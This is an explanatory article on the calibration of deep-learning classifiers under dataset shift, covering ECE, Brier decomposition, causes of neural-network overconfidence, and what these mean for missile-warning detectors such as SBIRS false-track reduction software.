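# Calibration of deep-learning classifiers under dataset shift, and what it means for attack detectors

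## What a detector's probability claims, and how dataset shift makes it wrong

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and most modern classifiers, including deep neural networks, assign a probability to each class. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. The idea is older than machine learning, and the meteorologist Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts of the weather in 1950. Many deep-learning researchers began studying calibration after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that large networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that their confidence is higher than the share of their predictions that are correct.

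An attack detector is a classifier that uses satellite or radar data to estimate the probability that an event is a missile launch or attack. If the detector is well calibrated, about 95% of the events to which it assigns a 95% probability of a launch are launches.

When a detector gives a 95% probability that a missile was launched, the number can't exactly match the outcome, because a missile either was launched or wasn't. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a forecast for a single case can match the outcome exactly only if the forecast is 0 or 1. The 95% therefore has to be a claim about a group of events. Of all the events to which the detector gives 95%, about 95 in every 100 should turn out to be launches. Whether that claim is true depends on which events are in the group, and dataset shift can change them. Dataset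 shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use.

### From sensor data to a probability

A network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces a raw score, the logit. With two classes (launch, no launch) there is one logit $z$, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

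The logit is therefore the log of the odds. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2.94 gives 95% (odds of 19 to 1), and 6.91 gives 99.9%.

With more than two classes, the network produces one logit per class, and the softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the classes are missile launch, wildfire and sunlight on cloud, with logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

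Both functions only squeeze scores into the range from 0 to 1, and neither uses a count of how often launches followed a given score. Training pushes the logits towards realistic odds on the training data, but the usual way of training also leaves many networks overconfident.

### Calibration is not accuracy

Confidence is the probability a classifier gives to the class it predicts. (A detector that puts a launch at 10% is predicting "no launch" with 90% confidence.) Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

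$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p) = p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This means that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The probability on the left is taken over some distribution of inputs and labels, so a detector can be calibrated only with respect to a particular population of events.

The definition also pools "launch" and "no launch" predictions, so it can hide unreliable alarms. For example, a detector might make 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence, of which 990 are "no launch" and 10 are "launch". If 950 of the "no launch" predictions are right and all 10 alarms are false, the group is still 95% correct, which matches the stated confidence. For an attack detector, it is more useful to compare the launch probability with the share of launches among cases given that probability.

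A detector can pass this stricter check and still be useless. Suppose launches make up 2% of the events a sensor records. A detector that reports 2% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a missile and a cloud the same probability. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that returning the average rate for every input is calibrated but uninformative. That detector is also 98% accurate if any probability under 50% counts as "no launch", so accuracy is a poor measure for rare events too. The reverse failure, a classifier that is accurate but poorly calibrated, is common in practice. On a standard image test, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but much worse calibrated.

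### Putting a number on the error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups of similar confidence, $B_1$ to $B_M$, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Leaving out the absolute-value bars gives the signed calibration gap, which is negative when the detector is overconfident on average. Here are both for 1,000 predictions, with invented figures:

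| Confidence group | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 63 | 0.63 | +0.03 | +0.003 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 225 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 522 | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.060 |

The absolute values in the last column add up to an ECE of 0.078. With their signs kept, the values add up to a signed gap of −0.072. The signed gap is smaller in magnitude because the detector is slightly underconfident in the lowest group, which cancels a little of the overconfidence elsewhere.

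A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. Perfect calibration is the diagonal. The three groups are at (0.60, 0.63), (0.80, 0.75) and (0.97, 0.87), so the curve starts just above the diagonal and then falls below it. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns against placing each point at the centre of its group instead of at the group's mean confidence, since that alone can move a point off the diagonal by half the group's width. The plain diagram also omits the number of predictions in each group, so it is better to add these counts.

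ECE is easy to read but has weaknesses. If it compares launch probabilities with launch frequencies, the useless 2% detector gets a perfect zero. The result also depends on how the samples are grouped, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that it is sensitive to small test sets. Lane reports that even the better grouping methods need at least 500 samples to detect a calibration error of 10% reliably, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%. He also notes a problem that matters for rare attacks. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.1% to events that happen 1% of the time, ECE is less than one percentage point, even though the stated risk is ten times too low.

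Two other measures need no groups. With $p_i$ the stated launch probability for event $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a launch and 0 otherwise, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr], \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. They differ mostly in how hard they punish certainty. A false alarm at 95% costs 3.0 in NLL and 0.90 in Brier score; at 99.9% it costs 6.9 and just under 1. A detector that gives a real launch a probability of exactly zero has an infinite NLL. One may well want that severity in an attack detector, but it also means that one mislabelled event in the test data can swamp the result. (Some authors sum the Brier score over both classes without dividing by two, which doubles every figure.)

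The Brier score splits into parts, and the derivation is short enough to give. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out as follows. Take a group of events that all get probability $p$, and let a fraction $q$ of them be launches. Their average squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $p=q$, so the best policy is to state the true frequency. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. NLL has it and ECE doesn't. Now let group $k$ hold a share $w_k$ of all events, and let $\bar{y}$ be the overall launch rate. Adding up the groups and rearranging the $q(1-q)$ terms gives

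$$\text{Brier} = R - S + U$$

The three terms are the reliability, $R=\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$, the resolution, $S=\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2$, and the uncertainty, $U=\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$.

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the detector separates events into groups with different launch rates. Uncertainty depends only on how common launches are, so no detector can change it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition to every proper score.

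Splitting the Brier score into reliability and resolution matters because a detector can score well and still be seriously overconfident about the events that set off its alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 events are launches. A detector that always reports 10% has zero reliability error and zero resolution, and its Brier score is 0.090. A second detector reports 95% for 100 events, of which 80 are launches, and 2% for the other 900, of which 20 are launches. Its reliability error is 0.002 and its resolution is 0.054, so its score is 0.038. It easily meets the rule in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) that a useful forecast has more resolution than reliability error. Yet it reports 95% for the events that set off its alarms, and only 80% of them are launches. Correcting this overconfidence perfectly would lower the score only to 0.036.

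Lane cautions that if every event gets its own distinct probability, as it usually does from a neural network, each event is a group of one. Resolution and uncertainty then cancel, and "reliability" equals the whole score. The split is informative only after similar probabilities are grouped.

### Three ways the data can change

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. This distribution factors as $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and the common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

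Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ doesn't. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. An example in missile warning is a detector trained on data showing launches over desert and open sea in clear air, which then has to work over snow, under high cloud, with the sun low. Sunlight on high clouds set off a Soviet launch alarm in 1983. A sensor condition is a combination of instrument, viewing geometry, background and weather, and any of these can be new.

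A change in the mix of inputs can hurt calibration even when the relation between input and label is intact. A network that had the relation right everywhere would stay calibrated, but real networks fit it well only where they had plenty of data, and errors that cancelled in the training mix stop cancelling when the mix changes. Suppose that when a detector reports 95%, it is right 99% of the time in clear air and 75% of the time under broken cloud, and that five-sixths of those reports come from clear air. The average is exactly 95%, so the detector looks perfectly calibrated. In a region where half of those reports come from cloudy scenes, a report of 95% is right only 87% of the time, and where all of them do, 75% of the time, even though neither the network nor the relation between images and launches has changed.

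Strictly speaking, a new instrument can also change that link. If it is so noisy that a plume and a glint look alike, an image may no longer be enough to tell which one is present. Researchers often use the term loosely enough to include this case. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, apply it to test images they had artificially corrupted, as long as the correct label was still one of the known classes.

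A change in how common attacks are is usually called prior probability shift. Launches look the same as before, so $P(X\mid Y)$ is fixed, but $P(Y)$ changes. As *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes, the probability of a class given the input can then change too. Suppose engineers balanced the training set so that half its events were launches, and the detector was calibrated on it. A report of 95% then means that the evidence favours a launch by 19 to 1. If only one event in 1,000 is a launch when the detector is in use, the odds become 19 to 999, and the correct probability is 1.9%. When the new rate is known, the correction is simple (here, subtracting 6.9 from every logit). But nobody has measured the rate of nuclear attacks, and it presumably rises sharply in a crisis.

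*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* holds that, under its assumptions, data alone can't distinguish these two shifts. For example, a sudden run of bright, plume-like signals could come from more launches or from a new background, and each needs a different correction.

The last case is an event of a kind absent from the training data, which might be a large meteor or a pipeline explosion. Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, so a network with classes for missile, wildfire and cloud must split that 100% among three wrong answers. A two-class detector has a correct answer available ("no launch"), but its training included no similar inputs with that label. When Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images that weren't digits, most methods still gave confident predictions.

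Real shifts tend to combine several changes. Four of the eight image data sets that Roschewitz and colleagues used do this, for instance with a new scanner, a new patient population and a different rate of disease. A new satellite could easily bring several changes at once too. Covariate shift is still the main subject here, because a new sensor condition causes it even when the missiles and their frequency stay the same.

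A detector can stay calibrated under covariate shift even if it becomes less accurate. Haze may cut its accuracy from 95% to 70%, but its probabilities remain calibrated if its confidence also falls to 70%. However, confidence often stays high when accuracy drops, and this can happen even if the detector is well calibrated on clean data drawn from the same conditions as the training set.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

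Two kinds of uncertainty are reasons for a detector to give a probability well below 100%. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the process that generates the data, while epistemic uncertainty is due to lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the first with a coin toss and the second with a Swahili word. Anyone should give heads a 50% probability before a toss, and studying earlier tosses won't improve that estimate. A person who knows no Swahili should also say 50% when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question.

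An attack detector's uncertainty about a faint flash a few pixels wide may be aleatoric. If launches and glints produce such flashes equally often, more examples would not help tell them apart. Its uncertainty about a sharp, bright streak recorded by an instrument absent from the training data is epistemic. The image may contain everything needed to classify the streak, but the network was not trained on images from that instrument. An output of 50% would not distinguish the two cases.

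Whether uncertainty is inherent depends on what the sensor measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, makes the same point. A second infrared band or a radar track might identify the faint flash.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that a common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data removes, is false as it stands. The paper's counterexample closely matches the case of a new sensor. It has two input regions, and all training data come from region 0, where the labels are coin flips. In region 1 a hidden bit determines the label, and the region 0 data contain no information about that bit. The probability for a region 1 label therefore stays at 50%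 however many training examples are collected from region 0, while one labelled example from region 1 removes the uncertainty entirely.

Young accepts that *some* data could still reduce the uncertainty, but one has to specify which data, and "collect more" usually means more of the same. The example is also extreme, since a real launch seen by an old satellite surely carries some information about how launches look to a new one. In intermediate cases, Young finds that when a small fraction of the training data comes from the missing region, the total number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. If one training event in 10,000 came from the new sensor, a few thousand more events in the same proportions would barely help.

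The remedies differ in which uncertainty they address. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, fitted on held-out data that usually come from the old conditions. It can correct general overconfidence, but it uses the same number for familiar and unfamiliar images. Deep ensembles average several separately trained networks, and Bayesian approximations average over many plausible settings of one network's weights. Both aim to address epistemic uncertainty. Where the training data don't settle the answer, the networks or settings can disagree, and averaging them makes the probability less extreme. If they agree on an unfamiliar input, the averaged probability stays as high as any single network's.

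## Why neural networks are overconfident, and more so on unfamiliar data

Neural networks can be overconfident even on clean data, mostly because of how they learn. Unfamiliar data tends to widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, for reasons that are less settled. Overconfidence on clean data is less widespread than it seemed in 2017, and some recent networks are underconfident instead. Under dataset shift, networks are still usually overconfident.

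### How training produces overconfidence

Guo and colleagues measured the ECE of the leading image classifiers of the time and of several networks that sorted news articles and film reviews. Most of the image classifiers were deep convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and pass the results through many layers. Before any correction, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. The highest was 16.5%, for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a 5-layer design from 1998, had an ECE of 4.9% on the same photographs.

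The networks had an ECE below 1% on two tasks, reading house numbers and sorting one collection of news stories. They were wrong only 2% to 3% of the time on these tasks, which left little room for overconfidence.

Guo and colleagues looked for possible causes of miscalibration by varying one feature of a network at a time. ECE was higher in ResNets with more layers or more filters per layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier, left a 6-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept lowering ECE well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Designers had been reducing weight decay, and the best networks of 2015 on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) used about a tenth as much as earlier ones. Guo and colleagues add that they can't claim any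 of these factors causes the miscalibration.

One proposed explanation starts from the fact that training minimises negative log-likelihood (NLL). Suppose a detector classifies every training event correctly, each with 95% confidence. Doubling its logits changes none of its decisions, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 361:1 and the confidence to 99.7%, which cuts the training NLL from 0.051 to 0.003.

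If the detector is right about 95% of new events, though, its original 95% confidence was correct. Doubling the logits leaves its accuracy on new events unchanged but raises its NLL on them from 0.20 to 0.30, because each mistake adds almost twice as much to the NLL. The training NLL doesn't include this penalty, since the detector makes no mistakes on the training events. This would also explain why network size and weight decay affect calibration. A large network can fit nearly all of its training examples, and weight decay makes it harder for the logits to keep growing.

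The same pattern appeared when Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test images got worse while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who picks the most accurate version will therefore tend to pick an overconfident one.

### Newer networks are not always overconfident

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that newer or more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated. Two of the best-calibrated families were the Vision Transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and relates each patch to the others, and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions. Within a family, larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean data, as Guo and colleagues had found.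 On strongly corrupted images, larger networks tended to be better calibrated in most families.

Many of these networks were pretrained on a large general collection of images before being fine-tuned on the task itself. Minderer and colleagues tested whether the amount of pretraining mattered by increasing the collection from 1.3 million to 300 million images. Accuracy improved, but after temperature scaling the ECE of one network was 0.0185 with the smallest collection, 0.0182 with the middle one and 0.0185 with the largest. They suspect the architecture matters more. They also found that, within one family, whether more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated could depend on the number of confidence groups used to calculate the ECE, so small differences in ECE deserve little weight.

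More recent work has found networks that are clearly underconfident on clean data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established image classifiers with three newer ones. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, classified 86.2% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and had an ECE of 0.094. It was underconfident, and if this held at every confidence level, its average confidence must have been about 77%. ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its ECE was only 0.038.

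When Hekler and colleagues added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, the older networks became more overconfident, as expected. The newer ones became less accurate, but their ECE fell. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups, and in the newer networks this cancelled some of the initial underconfidence. For example, if corruption cut a network's accuracy from 86% to 72% but its average confidence only from 77% to 72%, its confidence would match its accuracy by coincidence.

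This advantage disappeared on a specialised task. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on about 10,000 images of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, ECE rose with the error rate in every network, including ConvNeXt. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from training, particularly pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, and not from the architecture. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Minderer and colleagues' results, and neither study settles the question. The ViT that Hekler and colleagues tested had also been pretrained on a collection about the same size as ConvNeXt's, yet its calibration got worse under shift. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data, image augmentation and regularisation.

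*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) still describes neural networks as often poorly calibrated. Its experiments use 101-layer ResNets trained from scratch on small images, a setting close to that of 2017.

It is therefore no longer true that neural networks are generally overconfident on clean data. Many networks trained from scratch are, but a large pretrained network may err in either direction. The claim that shift raises confidence relative to accuracy has held up much better. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained, on satellite and aerial images, and almost all became more overconfident as the corruption increased. An attack detector has few classes, limited data and images unlike ordinary photographs. It therefore resembles the skin-lesion classifier more than an ImageNet one, and its designers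 shouldn't count on any initial underconfidence to protect it.

### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks becomes almost certain about extreme inputs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a simple component that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network that combines ReLUs with weighted sums is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logit for class $k$ has the form

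$$f_k(x) = v_k\cdot x + c_k$$

where $v_k$ and $c_k$ are constants for that region.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and later re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logits change linearly with $\alpha$, and the probability of the leading class $k$ is

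$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne k} e^{-\alpha (v_k-v_j)\cdot x\,-\,(c_k-c_j)}}$$

The leading class has the largest value of $v_k\cdot x$, so every exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, and $p_k$ approaches 1. This fails only in rare directions where two classes tie, and in regions where two classes have identical $v$, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a normally trained network.

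Suppose a detector's launch logit is $0.8a+1$, where $a$ is the strength of a signal as a multiple of normal brightness. At $a=1$ the logit is 1.8 and the launch probability is 0.86. At $a=10$ the logit is 9 and the probability is 0.9999. A signal ten times as bright as normal might come from a larger rocket, but it might also be reflected sunlight or a faulty instrument. If the training data contain nothing that bright, the detector has no evidence for being so certain. (Along a ray with a negative slope, it would become just as certain that there was no launch.)

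Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a fixed number, only slows this down. With a divisor of 2, the probability at $a=10$ drops to 0.989, but at $a=20$ it is 0.9998.

In a real detector, the effect of $a$ depends on the sensor and the preprocessing. Engineers usually normalise inputs by subtracting the average of the training data and dividing by its spread. This only changes the units, so the logit still grows with $a$. If the software instead divides each image by that image's own brightness, $a$ cancels out and the probability stays at 0.86. But this discards the absolute brightness, which may be useful evidence, and it doesn't help with a new background or noise pattern. A sensor can also saturate, so that beyond some point more light doesn't increase the reading. The table shows how each of these affects the example.

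| Signal $a$ | Fixed normalisation | Each image divided by its own brightness | Fixed normalisation, sensor saturates at $a=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.968 | 0.86 | 0.968 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.86 | 0.968 |

Saturation stops the logit from growing without limit, and Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. But networks can still be overconfident when their inputs are bounded. In one experiment, Hein and colleagues brightened images of random noise until networks trained on four standard data sets reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 to 28, depending on the data set. They then clipped the pixels back to the valid range, much as a saturated sensor would. Over 98% of the clipped images still produced more than 95% confidence. Random noise is a poor imitation of a new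 satellite's data, so the experiment shows only that such overconfidence is possible.

The theorem also doesn't cover many recent designs. Vision Transformers, for instance, rescale the signals inside the network and usually use smooth functions in place of ReLUs, so they aren't piecewise linear.

### When unfamiliar inputs lower confidence

There is also evidence that confidence often falls as inputs become less familiar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on shifted versions. They measured the size of each shift by how easily a simple classifier could tell the shifted data from the training data. The larger the shift, the closer the networks' predictions came to a constant. For classifiers, that constant was roughly the share of each class in the training set.

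Kang and colleagues traced this to the features, the intermediate numbers a network computes from an image. Unfamiliar images tended to produce smaller features in the later layers, so the constants built into those layers had more influence on the output. In the example, if $a$ stood for the size of the features instead of the brightness, shrinking $a$ to zero would leave a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Hein and colleagues' argument concerns inputs that grow along a ray, whereas a noisy or rotated image need not be larger than a normal one.

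The tendency has exceptions, such as inputs deliberately altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues can't fully explain when it holds. It is also less reassuring for an attack detector than for most classifiers. If launches make up half the training set, the detector's estimated probability of a launch would drift towards 50% on unfamiliar data, which is suitably cautious. With only 2% launches in the training set, it would drift towards 2%, and the detector could respond to an unfamiliar launch by reporting "no launch" with 98% confidence.

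Even when confidence falls, it may not fall far enough. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and its average confidence was 95% on test images of the same kind. Its confidence was lower on photographs of house numbers, as Kang and colleagues' results would suggest, but it still averaged 80% even though none of the ten classes was correct.

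### Features that change too little

A second possible mechanism is that a network's features hardly change when an image degrades. The network may learn to ignore disturbances such as haze or noise, which is normally desirable. But if haze hides the details that distinguish a launch from a glint, the network should become less certain, which requires its features to change. If they hardly change, neither do the logits, and confidence remains high while accuracy falls.

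Lehmann and colleagues looked for this in their satellite study, where each encoder turned an image into a list of features and a linear layer turned those features into class probabilities. They compared the features of clean and corrupted images using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that equals 1 when the overall arrangement of the images in feature space is unchanged. CKA averaged about 0.82 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

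The group of encoders with steadier features was also more overconfident. About 14% of its test images had a large change in features and a wrong answer given with over 90% confidence, compared with 6% for the other group. Steadier features can go with wrong answers because CKA compares the overall arrangement of features, and individual images can still move into the wrong class while that arrangement stays much the same.

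An encoder's CKA correlated positively with its rise in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption type and severity, but the median correlation was a modest 0.39 and only six of the 15 were statistically significant. The same encoders appear in every combination, so the 15 results are not independent.

Lehmann and colleagues treat the mechanism as a hypothesis, with good reason. One encoder, Panopticon, had steady features but was the least overconfident by their measure of confident errors. The two groups of encoders also differed in architecture, size and training recipe. Those pretrained on ordinary photographs had generally seen more artificial blur and colour changes during training, which one would expect to make their features steadier, but their features moved more than the other group's. The data therefore support a link between steady features and overconfidence better than they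 support any particular explanation of how the features became steady.

A rival explanation is that the network's features are too sensitive. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes many overconfident errors to fine, high-frequency detail, for example when a network identifies a vehicle from image noise instead of its shape. Part of the proposed remedy is to filter out some of that detail during training. Different networks could well have different problems, so the developers of an attack detector could add realistic noise or haze to recorded events and check how the detector's features and confidence change.

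### Why calibration on clean data gives little assurance

Two detectors could both use the logit $0.8a+1$ for signals up to twice the normal brightness ($a=2$). Above that, the first uses the same formula, while the second returns a logit of 0. If no clean event is brighter than $a=2$, the detectors give identical probabilities on every clean test, however large, so a clean test can't distinguish them. When a new sensor records a signal at $a=10$, the first gives a launch probability of 99.99% and the second gives 50%.

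Real networks aren't arbitrary functions, so good calibration on clean data might still predict good calibration on shifted data. Minderer and colleagues compared architectures and found that those with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on several shifted test sets, including drawings and sculptures of the same kinds of objects.

Lehmann and colleagues found almost no relationship between encoders' calibration on clean images and their calibration under cloud. They ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again under moderately severe cloud, then compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 for ECE and 0.39 for accuracy, so the more accurate encoders tended to stay more accurate. The low value for ECE may be partly because the encoders were nearly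 tied on clean data, where small changes can easily reorder them. Average clean ECEs were 0.034 for the satellite group and 0.038 for the group pretrained on photographs. Sixteen encoders are also too few to estimate $\tau$ precisely. Even so, under the same cloud one encoder had an ECE of 0.09 and all the others were above 0.2, a difference that would have been hard to predict from their clean scores.

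ConvNeXt had a much higher ECE than ViT on clean ImageNet photographs, but Hekler and colleagues found it more robust under shift. ECE on clean data doesn't show whether a network is already overconfident or is underconfident enough to offset some of the overconfidence that shift adds.

Even where the ranking does carry over, it doesn't indicate how large the error will be. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration generally worsened as corruption increased, though more slowly in the better families. The best-calibrated detector on clean data could remain the best of its group on a new sensor and still assign a 95% probability to events that are launches only 70% of the time.

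## The unfamiliar sensor conditions that missile warning meets

New sensors, new backgrounds, new rockets and worn equipment are routine in missile warning. How much they distort a detector's probabilities depends partly on where the detector sits in the warning system and what data it was trained on.

### From a launch to the operator

Infrared satellites detect a missile by the heat of its exhaust plume while the motor burns. The main American ones belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). According to Northrop Grumman's *Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, the system combines satellites in geosynchronous orbit, sensors on host satellites in highly elliptical orbits, and processing equipment on the ground. A geosynchronous satellite stays about 22,000 miles above the same longitude, so it watches the same part of the planet continuously.

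Ground radars send out radio pulses and time the echoes. Most can't see over the horizon, so they detect a missile later than a satellite does. But they can keep tracking it after the motor burns out and estimate from its path where it will land. The National Security Archive puts the warning time from the first generation of American infrared satellites at 25 to 30 minutes. The American radars of the 1960s were meant to give at least 15 minutes, according to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Defense Command study.

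Software on the ground picks out bright spots or echoes, removes the steady background and joins successive detections into a track, which records how one object moved and how strong its signal was. A learned classifier can be placed between this software and the operator who judges the tracks. A new sensor can upset the classifier because it changes the images and may also change how well the older software turns them into tracks.

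### What is public about learned classifiers

The best-documented example is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which the contractor Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), written for Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, reports that Space Force staff were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Operators routinely dismiss these false alarms, and almost none become crises. The software classifies each track as real or false from dozens of features, such as speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it could have cut the false ones by 80% without discarding a real event.

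Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives the same two figures, but Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* claims only a 70% cut.

If the monthly count and the ratio cover the same events, only about five of the 6,500 are real. That means one track in 1,201 is a missile before the software filters any out, and one in 241 after it removes 80% of the false ones. For a 95% probability on an unfiltered track to be correct, the evidence in the track must be about 22,800 times as likely to come from a missile as from anything else. A small error in how the classifier processes a new sensor's tracks could easily make that probability wrong.

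The claim that the software discarded no real event is also weaker than it sounds, because Sodders doesn't give the number of real tracks in the trial. At the usual ratio, 100,000 tracks would include about 83 real ones, and a classifier that misses one missile in 28 would have a 5% chance of catching them all. The trial is more reassuring if the engineers added real tracks, as they may well have done.

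None of these accounts includes a calibration figure, such as an ECE, a Brier score or a comparison of stated probabilities with outcomes. The 80% doesn't measure calibration, because a classifier can sort tracks well and still be poorly calibrated. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the software is a neural network or whether operators see a probability. Classified test reports may contain all of this information.

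The accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software classifies as false. Sodders wrote that the aim was to show operators fewer false events. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNet in January 2024 that the system would still present a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. An operator can overrule the software if it only labels such tracks, but if it hides them, an unfamiliar missile assigned a launch probability of 2% could disappear before anyone looks at it.

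It is unclear whether the software is in use. Sodders expected the Space Force to accept it for operations by the second quarter of fiscal 2025, which ended that March. Space Systems Command announced an acceptance for SBIRS in April 2025, but it was for transportable ground stations. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted a new processing system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Its developer, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and greater sensitivity, but gives no error rates. The official notice from Space Systems Command mentions neither machine learning nor the false-track software.

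The Pentagon is now looking for a more ambitious system. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", which would combine satellite images, radar and other sensor data with intelligence reports and show the result within five seconds. The system would produce "confidence-scored alerts", some of which could feed automated workflows without an analyst checking each one. Peck reports that bidders should demonstrate better speed and accuracy than existing systems, but mentions no requirement that the confidence scores be calibrated.

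Richter and Tom describe similar interests among Chinese researchers in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Several papers by authors with military affiliations use machine learning to combine measurements from different sensors into a single verdict on whether an object is a ballistic missile. The United States requires two physically different sources, normally satellites and radars, to confirm an attack before retaliating. Richter and Tom worry that a single verdict would make it harder to trace a detection to one kind of sensor, and that operators short of time might accept a confident verdict without waiting for two independent ones. The sensors could also share an error.

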